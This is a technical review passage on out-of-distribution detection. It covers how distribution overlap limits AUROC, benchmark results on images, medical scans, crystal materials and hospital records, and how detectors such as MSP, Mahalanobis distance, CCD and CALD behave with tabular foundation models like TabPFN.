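Even the label "far-OOD" covers a wide range. The four OOD sets traditionally paired with ImageNet are all labelled far-OOD, but *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) found that they included a re-encoded copy of an ImageNet validation image.

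### How overlap limits a detector

Suppose a measurement follows a standard normal distribution among ordinary patients, and its average is 0.2 standard deviations higher in an unfamiliar group. For a heart rate with a standard deviation of 15 beats per minute, that is a difference of three beats. The best detector simply ranks patients by the measurement, because the higher the value, the more likely it is to come from the unfamiliar group. If δ is the shift, the difference between two random patients, one from each group, has a mean of δ and a variance of 2, so

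AUROC = Φ(δ/√2)

where Φ(t) is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. For δ = 0.2, this gives about 56%. No detector can do better with this variable alone, however much data it learns from.

Without OOD examples, a detector has no information about whether the shift is upward or downward. If it scores patients by their distance from the mean, its AUROC is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the best possible AUROC. The lowest possible AUROC is 1 − p, which results from ranking patients in the reverse of the best order.

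| Shift in standard deviations | Best possible AUROC | Distance from the mean | Lowest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55.6% | 50.6% | 44.4% |
| 0.5 | 63.8% | 53.8% | 36.2% |
| 1 | 76.0% | 63.5% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 85.5% | 7.9% |

More variables can reduce the overlap. With 100 independent variables, each shifted by 0.2 standard deviations, the best possible AUROC is 92%, but reaching it requires knowing the direction of every shift. Mahalanobis distance, which treats all directions alike here, reaches only about 58%.

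Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, measured a similar loss on four ImageNet classifiers. When they used OOD images to choose how many activation directions to keep, Mahalanobis distance improved by more than ten points on average. But on the transformer they examined more closely, a choice that helped with one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. A user who doesn't know what the OOD data will look like can't make this choice.

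Familiar and unfamiliar classes can also overlap in a network's activations, even when people can easily tell them apart. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on photographs of dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%. Training never required the classifier to distinguish dogs from cats, so its activations for the two were similar.

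*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) formally defines overlap as a region where the in-distribution and OOD distributions both have positive density, and proves that no method can learn to detect OOD data under every possible pair of distributions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) adds that error-free detection is impossible in general when the distributions overlap. By this definition, two normal distributions overlap even when they are ten standard deviations apart and a detector almost never confuses them, so the theorems don't predict how low a particular AUROC will be.

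### Why overlap cannot reverse a ranking

If two groups were identical, every detector would have an AUROC of 50%, apart from random variation in the test sample. Overlap between the groups therefore pulls the AUROC of both good and bad detectors towards 50%. The AUROCs of 44% to 57% for most patient groups within one database fit this pattern.

MSP's AUROC of 13.4% for eICU patients, measured on thousands of patients, is evidence that the patients in the two databases differ considerably. Reversing the sign of the MSP score would raise the AUROC to 86.6%, so the best possible detector must do at least that well. If the databases differed in only one normally distributed variable, an AUROC of 86.6% would require a shift of about 1.6 standard deviations. Mahalanobis distance confirms the difference, with an AUROC of 98.9% on the same network.

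A mistake in building the test can also reverse a ranking. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) reports an AUROC of 32.6% for a detector on scanned documents, with memos as the intended OOD class. But the network had been trained on memos, and the detector's reference data included them, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 91.1%.

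Here too, overlap was not the cause. A classifier trained to tell memos from the other documents separated them perfectly, using the same measurements as the detector. The mistake doesn't explain the hospital result either, because the networks trained on MIMIC-IV had never seen eICU patients. Balachandran also checked 24 standard pairs of image datasets for signs of the same mistake. Only CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 showed them, which Balachandran attributes to the two being hard to tell apart rather than to a mistake in the test.

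### Harder photographs for the same classifier

If the test matters, harder OOD photographs should lower the scores even when the classifier stays the same. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) built such a test from mistakes in ImageNet. An earlier project had relabelled the 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a definite class. Annotators reviewed these and found that 655 showed something outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a fish that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". Another 962 contained an ImageNet class, and the remaining 980 were too ambiguous to use.

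The 655 images are difficult because people had already mistaken them for ImageNet classes. They also come from the same collection as the ID images, so a detector can't succeed by recognising a different style of photograph.

Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 21 post-hoc detectors on eight classifiers. They set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary images and measured the share of OOD images that the detector also accepted (FPR95). The best combination of detector and classifier still accepted 64.4% of the OOD images. On a ResNet-50, the best detector accepted 80.2%.

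The next table shows how much the result depends on the OOD images. For each set of images, it gives the best result among the 21 detectors, all using the EVA02-L classifier.

| OOD images | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Plants from iNaturalist | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% | 98.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| SSB hard | 33.1% | 92.7% |
| IN1k-OOD | 48.2% | 83.3% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 84.2% |

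With the classifier and ID images held constant, changing the OOD images shifts the best AUROC by about 16 points. This is a large effect, but the best detector still scores far above chance. AUROC is slightly lower on IN1k-OOD than on the new set, but the IN1k-OOD score may be too low because older sets include some pictures of ImageNet classes, and the test counts it as an error when a detector correctly accepts them.

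The images are hard for these detectors, but most can be distinguished from ordinary ones. Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that match pictures with text. Comparing each image with the ImageNet class names and thousands of other names suggested by a language model lowered the share of missed OOD images to about 51%. When they supplied the correct names of the OOD objects instead, the share fell to 6.0%. The model's representation therefore held enough information to separate most of the images, but using it required knowing which objects to look for.

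### Medical images

Changing the kind of image has a stronger effect. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 post-hoc detectors on 14 medical image datasets, grouped around three classifiers. The first recognises dividing cells in tissue samples, the second identifies instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and the third distinguishes brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

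| Detector | Tissue, near | Tissue, far | Surgery, near | Surgery, far | Brain, near | Brain, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViM | 62.7 | 84.8 | 81.1 | 55.3 | 98.4 | 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 63.2 | 90.9 | 76.5 | 51.5 | 96.2 | 100.0 |
| kNN | 61.6 | 90.2 | 55.4 | 37.8 | 97.7 | 100.0 |
| SCALE | 55.7 | 82.0 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 84.3 | 98.2 |
| ReAct | 57.4 | 84.9 | 48.4 | 25.9 | 70.2 | 77.5 |
| MSP | 55.9 | 80.9 | 50.2 | 32.5 | 53.5 | 78.5 |
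| Energy | 56.9 | 84.5 | 40.2 | 34.3 | 49.4 | 69.7 |
| DICE | 54.2 | 79.1 | 53.3 | 22.7 | 26.1 | 23.7 |

SCALE, the best post-hoc detector for near-OOD images on ImageNet, averages 59.7% on the near-OOD tests here, compared with 80.7% for ViM. Distance-based detectors generally do better than confidence-based ones, as they did on hospital records. As with the plain hospital network, MSP on the surgery classifier is at chance for near-OOD images and tends to give far-OOD images (bowel polyps and eye operations) higher confidence than in-distribution ones.

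Gutbrod and colleagues traced one reversal to a single class. On images from robotic operations on pigs, the confidence-based detectors had an average AUROC of 33.7%. The surgery classifier labelled many of the unfamiliar instruments in these images as "grasper", with an average probability of 94%, compared with 79% for graspers in ordinary images. The activations of the unfamiliar instruments also lay close to those of graspers.

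Pixel values have limits, so this can't be the same failure as the one caused by recording a patient's weight in grams. A classifier can also become overconfident when an unfamiliar input happens to have the properties it uses to recognise one class. This may be more likely with few classes, since every input has to go into one of them. The hospital task has only two classes, but no one has tested whether having so few contributes to its reversed scores.

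*OpenMIBOOD* shows that detector rankings from natural images don't carry over to medical images. Gutbrod and colleagues suggest that medical images may favour distance-based detectors because they vary less than ordinary photographs and have fewer classes, but didn't vary either property separately. The three medical tests also use different classifiers from ImageNet's, so the change in rankings can't be attributed to the OOD images alone, whereas in the comparison on EVA02-L it can.

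A version of Mahalanobis distance that combines several layers of the network had the highest scores, averaging 96.1% on the near-OOD tests. Much of this success seems to come from detecting differences in scanner and staining method. On tissue samples, it separated a new cancer type almost perfectly when the scanner, institution and species were also new, but it did much worse on a different cancer type from the same scanner and institution.

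This method also used OOD images to set the weight of each layer. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) found that detectors tuned this way can learn to recognise a particular OOD dataset. Their scores improved on new images from that dataset but not on other datasets. In *OpenMIBOOD*, the method still scored between 98.5% and 100% on the far-OOD datasets, which weren't used for tuning, so its success doesn't come only from recognising the tuning dataset.

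### Rankings that change with the data

Detector rankings also vary across ordinary image datasets. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared detectors on 16 pairs of image datasets, using the same network and no OOD examples for tuning. No detector was best on every pair. Mahalanobis distance beat ODIN on 12 of the 16 with the full training sets, but on only three with 10% of the training data. The researchers attribute this drop to the difficulty of estimating the covariance from few examples.

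Two artificial datasets show why neither confidence nor distance is always better. In the first, the OOD points lie far from both the training data and the class boundary. MSP assigns them higher confidence than it assigns ordinary points and scores 0%, while a distance-based detector scores 100%. In the second, the OOD points lie near the class boundary, close to a few unusual training points. MSP scores 100% and the distance-based detector scores 32.5%.

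Both classifiers are linear and label every ordinary test point correctly, so a ranking can be completely reversed even without a deep network or tabular data. Whether this happens depends on where the OOD data lie relative to the decision boundary, which is one reason a test with a single OOD group can be misleading.

Even the random starting point of training can change how detectors rank. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained the same network repeatedly on CIFAR-10 and used images of house numbers as OOD data. The network's accuracy barely changed between runs, but kNN's rank among seven detectors ranged from second to seventh. Drawing a different random sample of OOD images had almost no effect. A study with one training run can therefore give precise scores without showing which detector is better.

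### Near-chance results on materials

A recent benchmark outside medicine more directly separates the effect of a difficult test from that of a weak detector. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) studied graph neural networks that predict properties of crystals, such as stiffness or refractive index. These networks represent atoms as points and pass information between neighbouring ones. Yu and colleagues split each collection of crystals by a simple rule, such as whether a material contains oxygen or whether it has a cubic structure, then used the larger group as ID data and the smaller one as OOD data.

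Combining five properties, four networks and 15 rules gave 264 usable settings. Each of the 15 unsupervised detectors had a median AUROC within one point of 50%. The best, which compares the direction of activation vectors with those of the training data, had a mean AUROC of 53.1%. MSP and energy were not in the comparison because these networks predict a number and have no class probabilities.

Yu and colleagues then trained classifiers, called probes, on the activations with the correct ID and OOD labels. A probe can't be used as a detector in practice, but it shows whether the activations contain a difference that a detector could find. For refractive index and shear stiffness (resistance to a change of shape), the probes averaged about 60% and came close to 100% in some settings, so the detectors missed information in the activations. For the other three properties, the probes also stayed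 at chance.

For those properties, the network itself seems to lose the information that distinguishes the groups. Some groups differed clearly in chemical composition, yet the probes couldn't detect this in the activations. Yu and colleagues argue that a network can predict a material's resistance to compression from broad qualities such as density, without encoding which elements the material contains. Detectors that use the composition directly might do better, but the benchmark didn't test any.

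Other splits may not have produced OOD data. Highly symmetrical crystals sometimes lay closer to the average ID material than a random sample of ID materials did. Yu and colleagues therefore warn that splitting data by a rule doesn't automatically make one group OOD.

Parts of the benchmark also need checking. Yu and colleagues' rules for "cubic" and "high symmetry" select exactly the same crystals, but one network's refractive-index error on the OOD group is 1.20 under the first rule and 0.54 under the second. Probes of networks trained on shear stiffness often recognised oxides with an AUROC above 90%, but probes of networks trained on compression never exceeded 63% on any split, although both tasks have 10,987 materials. A mistake in matching materials to groups could cause such discrepancies. For at least refractive index and shear stiffness, two detectors also stayed within about five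 points of chance under three other ways of splitting the data.

### An unfamiliar source or an unreliable prediction?

*MOOD* also measured whether predictions got worse on the OOD materials. For one network, the average error in refractive index rose from 0.49 to 1.56 on materials containing elements such as chlorine or fluorine. On nitrides, it fell from 0.33 to 0.26. A detector that recognises data from a different source should flag both groups, but withholding the nitride predictions would discard some of the network's better results.

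To compare detection with the change in error, Yu and colleagues calculated

g = log₁₀(average OOD error / average ID error)

for each setting and fitted a straight line, AUROC = α + βg. The error was higher on OOD materials in 153 of the 264 settings. Among these, the slope for the best detector was 0.60, so settings in which the error doubled had an AUROC about 18 points higher than those in which it stayed the same. The change in error accounted for 45% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 27% across all 264 settings.

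A likely reason is that when a shift moves the activations far from the training data, it affects both the detector and the prediction. But users can't predict from the analysis whether a detector will work, because calculating g requires the true values for the OOD materials. The settings also share networks and materials, so they provide less evidence than 153 separate experiments would.

In a further test, Yu and colleagues withheld the predictions for the materials that a detector found most unusual. A score of 0 meant this worked no better than withholding predictions at random, and a score of 1 meant the worst predictions were always removed first. Eight detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37. They were nearly useless for identifying the OOD group but still helped somewhat in avoiding errors.

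A detector can also flag a shift that doesn't make the prediction wrong. For example, a medical detector may flag data from a new scanner even though the diagnosis is still correct. The AUROC for distinguishing hospital A's data from hospital B's therefore doesn't measure whether a prediction can be trusted. Some detectors for tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables, are designed to flag only harmful shifts.

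### Choosing a detector for a hospital

Zadorozhny and colleagues propose that hospitals build tests from situations that could arise with their own model. The tests use three groups of patients: those outside the model's fixed criteria, such as an age limit; those whose eligibility can change, such as by starting or stopping a treatment; and those with a new or rare disease. If the hospital excluded such patients when it developed the model, it can use their records directly. Otherwise, it can leave a group out of the training data and retrain the detector.

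They tried this with six detectors on intensive-care data from Amsterdam. The model was meant to predict, at discharge, whether a patient would die or return to intensive care within seven days. They treated patients on their last day in intensive care as in-distribution and patients with longer left to stay as out-of-distribution. Five of the six detectors had higher AUROCs the further patients were from discharge. A normalising flow had a nearly perfect AUROC for patients four or five days from discharge.

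The flow also detected patients on drugs that support the heart or blood pressure, with AUROCs as high as 97% to 98%. It scored above 90% for patients with confirmed or suspected COVID-19, while the autoencoder and PPCA scored above 70% on the confirmed cases. These scores are much higher than those for age or sex, even though all the patients were treated in the same unit. Clinical tests are not always hard, because serious illness and intensive treatment change many measurements at once, which leaves less overlap.

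Some of the results are less certain. The COVID-19 group had only 130 confirmed patients, and their records were collected separately, so differences in recording could have helped the detectors. The flow did badly on patients who died and had an autopsy, but that group had only four people. Zadorozhny and colleagues didn't include MSP or energy, so we can't tell from their results whether confidence scores would have reversed the ranking on these groups.

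They also recommend checking why a detector flags a patient. SHAP, a method that divides a score among the input variables, can show which measurements contributed most. In one test, the hospital splits its patients by a known variable, such as heart rate, and checks whether that variable ranks high in the explanation. Doctors can also review the most unusual patients. The SHAP explanations took about 1.8 seconds per patient for the autoencoder and PPCA, but 68 seconds for the local outlier factor, which could matter if doctors need an answer at the bedside.

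Detectors need a separate check on patients with rare outcomes. Only 4.9% of the Amsterdam patients died or returned to intensive care, so a detector might mistake these patients for OOD. Withholding their predictions would make the model least available for the patients it is supposed to identify.

None of these tests measures whether the model's predictions are worse for the patients a detector flags. Once outcomes are known, a hospital could measure this by comparing the model's errors with and without the flagged patients.

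It would also need to estimate how many alarms are correct. AUROC doesn't depend on how common OOD inputs are, and *MOOD* and *TS-OOD* both used equal numbers of ID and OOD samples. In a hospital, unfamiliar patients may be rare. If a share π of inputs is OOD, and the detector flags a share t of these and a share f of ordinary inputs, the share of correct alarms is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Suppose 1% of a hospital's patients are OOD, and the detector catches 80% of them and raises false alarms for 5% of ordinary patients. Among 10,000 patients, it flags 80 of the 100 OOD patients and 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones. Only 80 of the 575 alarms, about 14%, are correct. In a test with equal numbers of both groups, 94% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct in the hospital, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8%.

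## Do tabular foundation models remove the problem?

Most of the failures so far came from small networks trained on a single table. A tabular foundation model is a transformer pretrained on millions of tables, and it can make predictions for a new table without further training. This removes some of the conditions that make plain networks overconfident, but confidence scores still fail. In a benchmark from November 2026, MSP on such a model had an AUROC between 13% and 24% on four of 14 tables.

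### Predictions without retraining

The user gives a tabular foundation model labelled rows, known as the context, along with new rows, and the model returns class probabilities for the new rows without changing its weights. *TabPFN* (2022) introduced the best-known family of these models and tested it on tables with up to 1,000 training rows and 100 numerical variables. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes the company's latest version, which handles a million rows with 200 variables.

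For pretraining, a computer program invents relationships between variables, generates a table from them and hides some of the labels. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to minimise

L(θ) = E[−log q_θ(y | x, D)]

where D is the context, x is a row with a hidden label y, and q_θ is the probability that the network gives to that label. Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *TabICLv2*, used about 35 million artificial tables.

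In theory, the pretrained model approximates the best possible prediction for tables like the artificial ones. *TabCUQ* (2026) notes that a real network may fall short because of its design, limited pretraining data or imperfect optimisation. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström et al., 2026) also points out that the hidden rows in pretraining come from the same process as the context rows. Pretraining therefore includes no examples of the shift in data that a second hospital or a broken sensor would cause.

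*TabICL* (2025) describes a related design with three transformers. One relates each value to the rest of its column, another condenses every row into a single vector, and the last compares the vectors of new rows with those of labelled rows. TabPFN-3 has adopted this structure, and its final step resembles a nearest-neighbour search:

p = Σₙ αₙyₙ, with αₙ = exp(q·kₙ/√d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ/√d)

Here q is a vector of length d for the new row, kₙ is a vector of the same length for context row n, and yₙ is the label of context row n. If three context patients get weights of 70%, 20% and 10%, and only the first died, the predicted probability of death is 70%. The model averages several such calculations.

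This step also affects the energy score. TabPFN-3 uses log p as its logits, and the probabilities add up to one, so in a single pass without temperature scaling, the energy is −log 1 = 0 for practically every input. An energy-based detector that worked with an older version could lose all ability to tell inputs apart after an upgrade.

### Extreme values

The proof that confidence approaches 100% far from the data applies to ReLU classifiers, and tabular foundation models don't train a new one for each table. They also contain normalisation layers, which limit how large activations can become. But a weighted average of labels can still be overconfident. If all the weight falls on patients who survived, the predicted probability of survival is 100%, however little the new patient resembles them.

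A longer vector q makes this more likely. If the exponents for two context rows are 2 and 1, the weights are 73% and 27%. If q becomes ten times as long, the exponents are 20 and 10, and the first row gets nearly all the weight. Normalisation restricts the length of q but not its direction.

Nguyen and colleagues describe a different limit, in which a very unfamiliar row is equally similar to every context row. The attention weights then even out, and all such rows get the same prediction. Nguyen and colleagues treat this argument as an idealisation because it assumes a single attention layer. Even if it held, MSP could fail. If the weights in TabPFN-3's last step were equal, the predicted probabilities would be the class frequencies of the context. In MIMIC-IV, 12.6% of patients died, so a completely unfamiliar patient would get an 87.4% probability of survival. MSP would then give that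 patient higher confidence than ordinary patients whose outcome is hard to predict.

Preprocessing also limits extreme values. Prior Labs combine several versions of each table, transformed by robust scaling with soft clipping, quantile transformations and standard scaling. A quantile transformation replaces a value with its rank in the training data, and usually gives the same top rank to everything above the training maximum. A heart rate of 80 mistyped as 800 would then look like the highest heart rate in the training data. Like clipping, this limits the value but hides how wrong it is. *ICLAD* (2026), a related model for anomaly detection, clips standardised values at ±100. A weight entered in grams, at 4,496 standard deviations, would become 100 and still stand out.

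Rescaling a whole table has little effect on these models. In *Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?* (2026), standard scaling changed the latest TabPFN's score on one table from 0.843 to 0.845. This result doesn't apply to a unit error in one new row, because the context stays in the old units.

The closest thing to a direct test is a toy example in *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (McCarter, 2025). McCarter gave the first version of TabPFN two training points, at −1 and 1, and its predictions became less certain beyond them, whereas a plain ReLU network usually becomes more certain. With TabPFN v2, however, the predicted probabilities rose and fell unevenly.

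No published study appears to have repeated the hospital corruption test, which multiplies a single variable by 10, 100 or 1,000, on TabPFN or TabICL. Nguyen and colleagues list out-of-range values among the problems they did not test. A repeat would have to alter the raw values and run the model both with and without its built-in preprocessing, because otherwise a good result could come from either the transformer or the clipping.

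### Irrelevant variables and unseen classes

Overlap between ID and OOD data limits every detector, whichever model it uses. Irrelevant variables also remain a problem. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) reports that TabPFN's predictions are robust when a table contains many irrelevant variables, though the tables tested were all below TabPFN v2's size limits. But as with any classifier, MSP misses changes in the variables that the model ignores.

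These models also cannot assign an input to a class that is missing from the context. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments*, left out one class at a time and treated it as OOD. TabPFN v2 had AUROCs of 51.1%, 52.2%, 53.3% and 66.7% on four tables. A plain MLP did better on two of them, including one about red wine, where it scored 70.0% and TabPFN v2 scored 53.3%. Cheng and colleagues still see potential in TabPFN v2's results. However, all seven models' scores on the two wine tables are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests that they were computed from very few comparisons, so even 66.7% is weak evidence.

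### Telling a new source from a new class

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) study a harder version of this task in *CCD*. Suppose a marketplace uses a model to sort listings into categories. A new seller's listing in a known category should pass, but a listing from an unknown category should trigger an alarm, even though both are unfamiliar. Wu and colleagues would count the new seller's listing as ID, although a change of source counts as OOD in the comparisons between hospitals.

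The benchmark uses TabPFN v2 as the predictor on 14 tables with at least three classes each. In each table, the OOD class is the smallest one with at least 30 rows. All test rows come from sources or time periods absent from the context.

Their detector, Context-Calibrated Detection (CCD), first measures how ordinary rows score when their source is unfamiliar. Without retraining, it splits the sources in the context into at most five groups, removes one group at a time, and scores the removed rows using the rest of the context. CCD also removes random sets of rows to see how rows from familiar sources score.

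CCD uses four scores for each new row:

- the average distance to the ten nearest context rows;
- the same distance, but only along the directions that best separate the known classes;
- the Mahalanobis distance of the model's activations;
- the MSP score.

It puts each score t on a common scale by ranking it among the n reference scores from removed sources:

u = Φ⁻¹((number of reference scores ≤ t + ½) / (n + 1))

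Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function Φ. If 90 of 99 reference scores are no higher than t, the fraction is 0.905 and u is about 1.31. An ordinary row from a new seller should therefore get a typical u, even if it lies far from the context.

CCD then adds the three distances, giving less weight to those that react strongly to a new source. The weight is proportional to 1 − 2|S − ½|, where S is the share of pairs in which a row from an unfamiliar source scores higher than one from a familiar source. If S is 60%, this factor is 0.8; if S is 90%, it is 0.2. After dividing the sum by its standard deviation on the removed rows, CCD has a combined distance v. The final score adds the rescaled MSP score u_c:

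s = (v + a·u_c) / (1 + a)

The weight a is the share of removed rows that the model still predicts with more than 90% confidence. If the model is never that confident about unfamiliar sources, a is zero and only the distances count. CCD needs no OOD examples, but it needs the source of each row and assumes that future sources resemble those in the context.

The table compares CCD with six of the other 16 detectors. Figures are percentages averaged over the 14 tables, except for the lowest AUROC. The last column uses ID rows from familiar sources and the same OOD rows.

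| Detector | AUROC | FPR95 | Lowest AUROC on any table | AUROC, familiar sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 56.6 | 68.1 | 13.1 | 67.6 |
| Energy | 58.0 | 68.4 | 12.6 | 67.7 |
| kNN on inputs | 74.2 | 59.1 | 48.5 | 78.6 |
| kNN on activations | 67.5 | 64.2 | 18.7 | 83.8 |
| Mahalanobis on inputs | 71.2 | 63.9 | 46.5 | 73.8 |
| Mahalanobis on activations | 73.6 | 59.9 | 50.6 | 85.6 |
| CCD | 81.8 | 50.3 | 48.8 | 86.5 |

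CCD did best on average. It was 7.4 points better than a version of kNN tuned to react as little as possible to new sources, and won on 12 of the 14 tables. Its 6.9-point lead over TabPFN's own unsupervised outlier detector was not statistically significant. An FPR95 of 50.3% presumably means that a detector set to catch 95% of the unknown-class rows also flags half of the ordinary ones, which is too many for most uses.

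The results also depend on which class is treated as OOD. When Wu and colleagues held out the second-smallest class instead, CCD's AUROC fell to 68.9%, against 64.1% for the tuned kNN. The smallest classes may be more distinctive. CCD still led the tuned kNN by 5.8 points when each class with at least 30 rows served in turn as the OOD class.

### Why MSP still reverses the ranking

The four tables with MSP scores between 13% and 24% don't all fail in the same way. On one, which covers gesture phases, TabPFN's median confidence was 98% for known classes from familiar sources, 51% for known classes from new sources, and 76% for the unknown class. Its confidence fell on both kinds of unfamiliar rows, but it fell further on the known classes from new sources, which should have passed.

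On the other three tables, confidence rose with distance from the context. This is the same overconfidence that plain networks have, without a classifier trained on the table. It also conflicts with the simplified model that Wu and colleagues use to explain in-context prediction:

p(y | x) = (απ_y + Σᵢ βᵢ·1[yᵢ = y]) / (α + Σᵢ βᵢ)

Each context row adds a weight βᵢ to its own class, and the weight shrinks with distance. The constants π_y are starting probabilities, and α sets their strength. With two classes, α = 1 and starting probabilities of 50%, confidence is 90% if the nearby rows all belong to one class and their weights total 4. If those rows are farther away and their weights total only 0.1, confidence drops to 55%. The model can explain the low confidence for new sources, but not the three tables where confidence increased.

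Distances remained useful on these tables. kNN on the inputs scored between 83% and 86% on two of them, and CCD scored between 77.4% and 87.4% on all four tables where MSP failed. MSP still carries some information overall, since removing it from CCD lowered the average AUROC by 3.3 points.

In-context models may be more sensitive to a new source than ordinary models. When the ID rows came from new rather than familiar sources, MSP's AUROC fell by 8.5 to 9.2 points on three foundation models, compared with 5.1 points on CatBoost, which combines decision trees, and 2.1 points on TabM, a neural network trained on each table.

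### Looking for harmful shifts

Nguyen and colleagues want an alarm only when a shift makes predictions worse. Their method, Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement (CALD), tests a batch of 128 rows at a time. It keeps some labelled ordinary rows as anchors and briefly retrains the decoder, the last part of the model, on the sum of two losses:

L = L_anchor + L_batch

L_anchor is small when the model predicts the anchors correctly, and L_batch is small when its predictions for the new batch differ from its original ones. With two classes, L_batch is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the class it did not originally predict.

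If the batch resembles the anchors, these goals conflict, because changing the predictions for the batch also worsens those for the anchors. If the batch is very different, the decoder can change its predictions for the batch with less effect on those for the anchors, so the anchor loss is lower. To set a threshold, CALD first repeats the procedure with 50 ordinary batches. It raises an alarm if the new batch's anchor loss falls among the lowest 5% of those results.

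With 50 ordinary batches, the theoretical false-alarm rate is at most 5% + 1/51, or about 7%, when the new data follow the old distribution. This bound requires fixed settings, but the main comparison used OOD data to choose the learning rate. Nguyen and colleagues report similar average detection with a fixed learning rate. They also prove that very unfamiliar batches give a lower anchor loss, but none of the ten benchmarks they checked meets the proof's conditions.

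The evaluation compared CALD with 15 other signals on TabPFN v2.5 and TabICLv2. Seven datasets were ordinary tables, and seven contained images or text that other pretrained networks had converted into columns of numbers, so the same kind of predictor handled both. A shift counted as harmful if accuracy fell by more than about 4.8 points.

The next table shows the average results for each group, as percentages of batches. Harmful shifts occurred in two of the ordinary tabular datasets and five of the image and text datasets. False alarms are alarms on the remaining datasets, where the data changed without a large loss of accuracy.

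| Detector | Harmful shifts detected, tables | Harmful shifts detected, images and text | False alarms, tables | False alarms, images and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 87.0 | 98.6 | 65.6 | 29.5 |
| Energy | 58.0 | 99.4 | 74.4 | 59.5 |
| GradNorm | 62.0 | 95.8 | 70.0 | 27.5 |
| kNN | 99.5 | 80.4 | 95.4 | 61.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 100 | 49.6 | 96.6 | 64.5 |
| ViM | 96.5 | 36.0 | 82.8 | 16.0 |
| CALD with TabPFN | 85.5 | 73.0 | 58.4 | 40.5 |
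| CALD with TabICL | 85.5 | 99.4 | 56.4 | 8.0 |

Energy detected almost every harmful shift in images and text but only 58% in ordinary tables. Mahalanobis distance detected all of the harmful shifts in tables but only about 50% in images and text. This fits the pattern from hospital records, and a difference in network design can't explain it. But only two of the tables had harmful shifts, one about heart disease and one about forest cover. The groups also differ in the kinds of shift they contain, and the converted images and text have no raw units or categories. The comparison therefore suggests that the source of the data matters, but not which property is responsible.

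The forest-cover data also produced opposite results for MSP. It raised an alarm for every batch when Nguyen and colleagues changed the range of elevations, but scored below 24% when Wu and colleagues held out a class. The two groups used different versions of TabPFN, but a detector's success on one kind of change doesn't guarantee success on another, even with similar data.

As with the probabilistic circuit, testing batches of rows makes detection much easier. If a shift moves a score by 0.3 standard deviations, a detector that tests single rows has an AUROC of about 58%. The average over 128 independent rows moves by 0.3·√128, or 3.4 standard errors, which is easy to detect.

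On tables with harmless shifts, kNN and Mahalanobis distance flagged more than 95% of batches. They detected a real change in source, but the change did little damage to the predictions. On an income table, where the model was 9.4 points more accurate on the OOD group, MSP flagged every batch and CALD flagged none. But CALD flagged at least 92% of batches on the bank marketing and diabetes tables, whose shifts were also harmless, so it only partly solves this problem.

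### Uncertainty and accuracy in other studies

*On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compared TabPFN v2.5 at predicting numbers with Gaussian processes, which typically become less certain as inputs move away from the training data. The tests used six mathematical functions with 4 to 40 inputs, two real datasets, and 20 training sets for each setting. For each prediction, the models gave an interval meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. The score was the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which the true value fell outside it, so lower scores are better.

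Neither TabPFN nor the Gaussian process was consistently better. On a buckling problem with 40 training rows and little noise, TabPFN scored 0.66 and the Gaussian process 1.57 (lower is better), even though TabPFN's predictions were less accurate. On the Griewank function, with ten inputs and 100 training rows, the Gaussian process scored 0.11 and TabPFN 2.46. All the test points came from the same range as the training data, so good intervals here don't show that TabPFN becomes less certain about OOD inputs.

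*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) measured prediction under shift, not detection. It tested nine models on up to three datasets: loan repayment, lead in children's blood, and voter turnout. The OOD set differed from the context in the share of defaults for the loans, the level of household poverty for blood lead, and the region for turnout. For turnout, the context contained 37,548 people from outside the American South, and the OOD set contained 23,103 Southerners.

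The AUROC for the prediction task fell by between 0.3 and 6 points, although some models improved slightly on some data. It fell most on lead exposure and least on turnout. Loza and colleagues also conclude that pretraining on real tables does not make models more robust, but this comparison is unreliable because they classify TabPFN as pretrained on real data, while Prior Labs say that TabPFN-3 used only artificial tables. A more reliable finding is that models that predicted better on ID data generally also predicted better on OOD data, although their accuracy did not fall by less between the two.

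Pretraining on artificial tables that change over time did not remove the problem when Nguyen and colleagues tested it. They ran Drift-Resilient TabPFN, an existing model pretrained this way, on their 14 datasets. Its accuracy on OOD data was 1.4 points lower on average, and every shift that had been harmful remained harmful.
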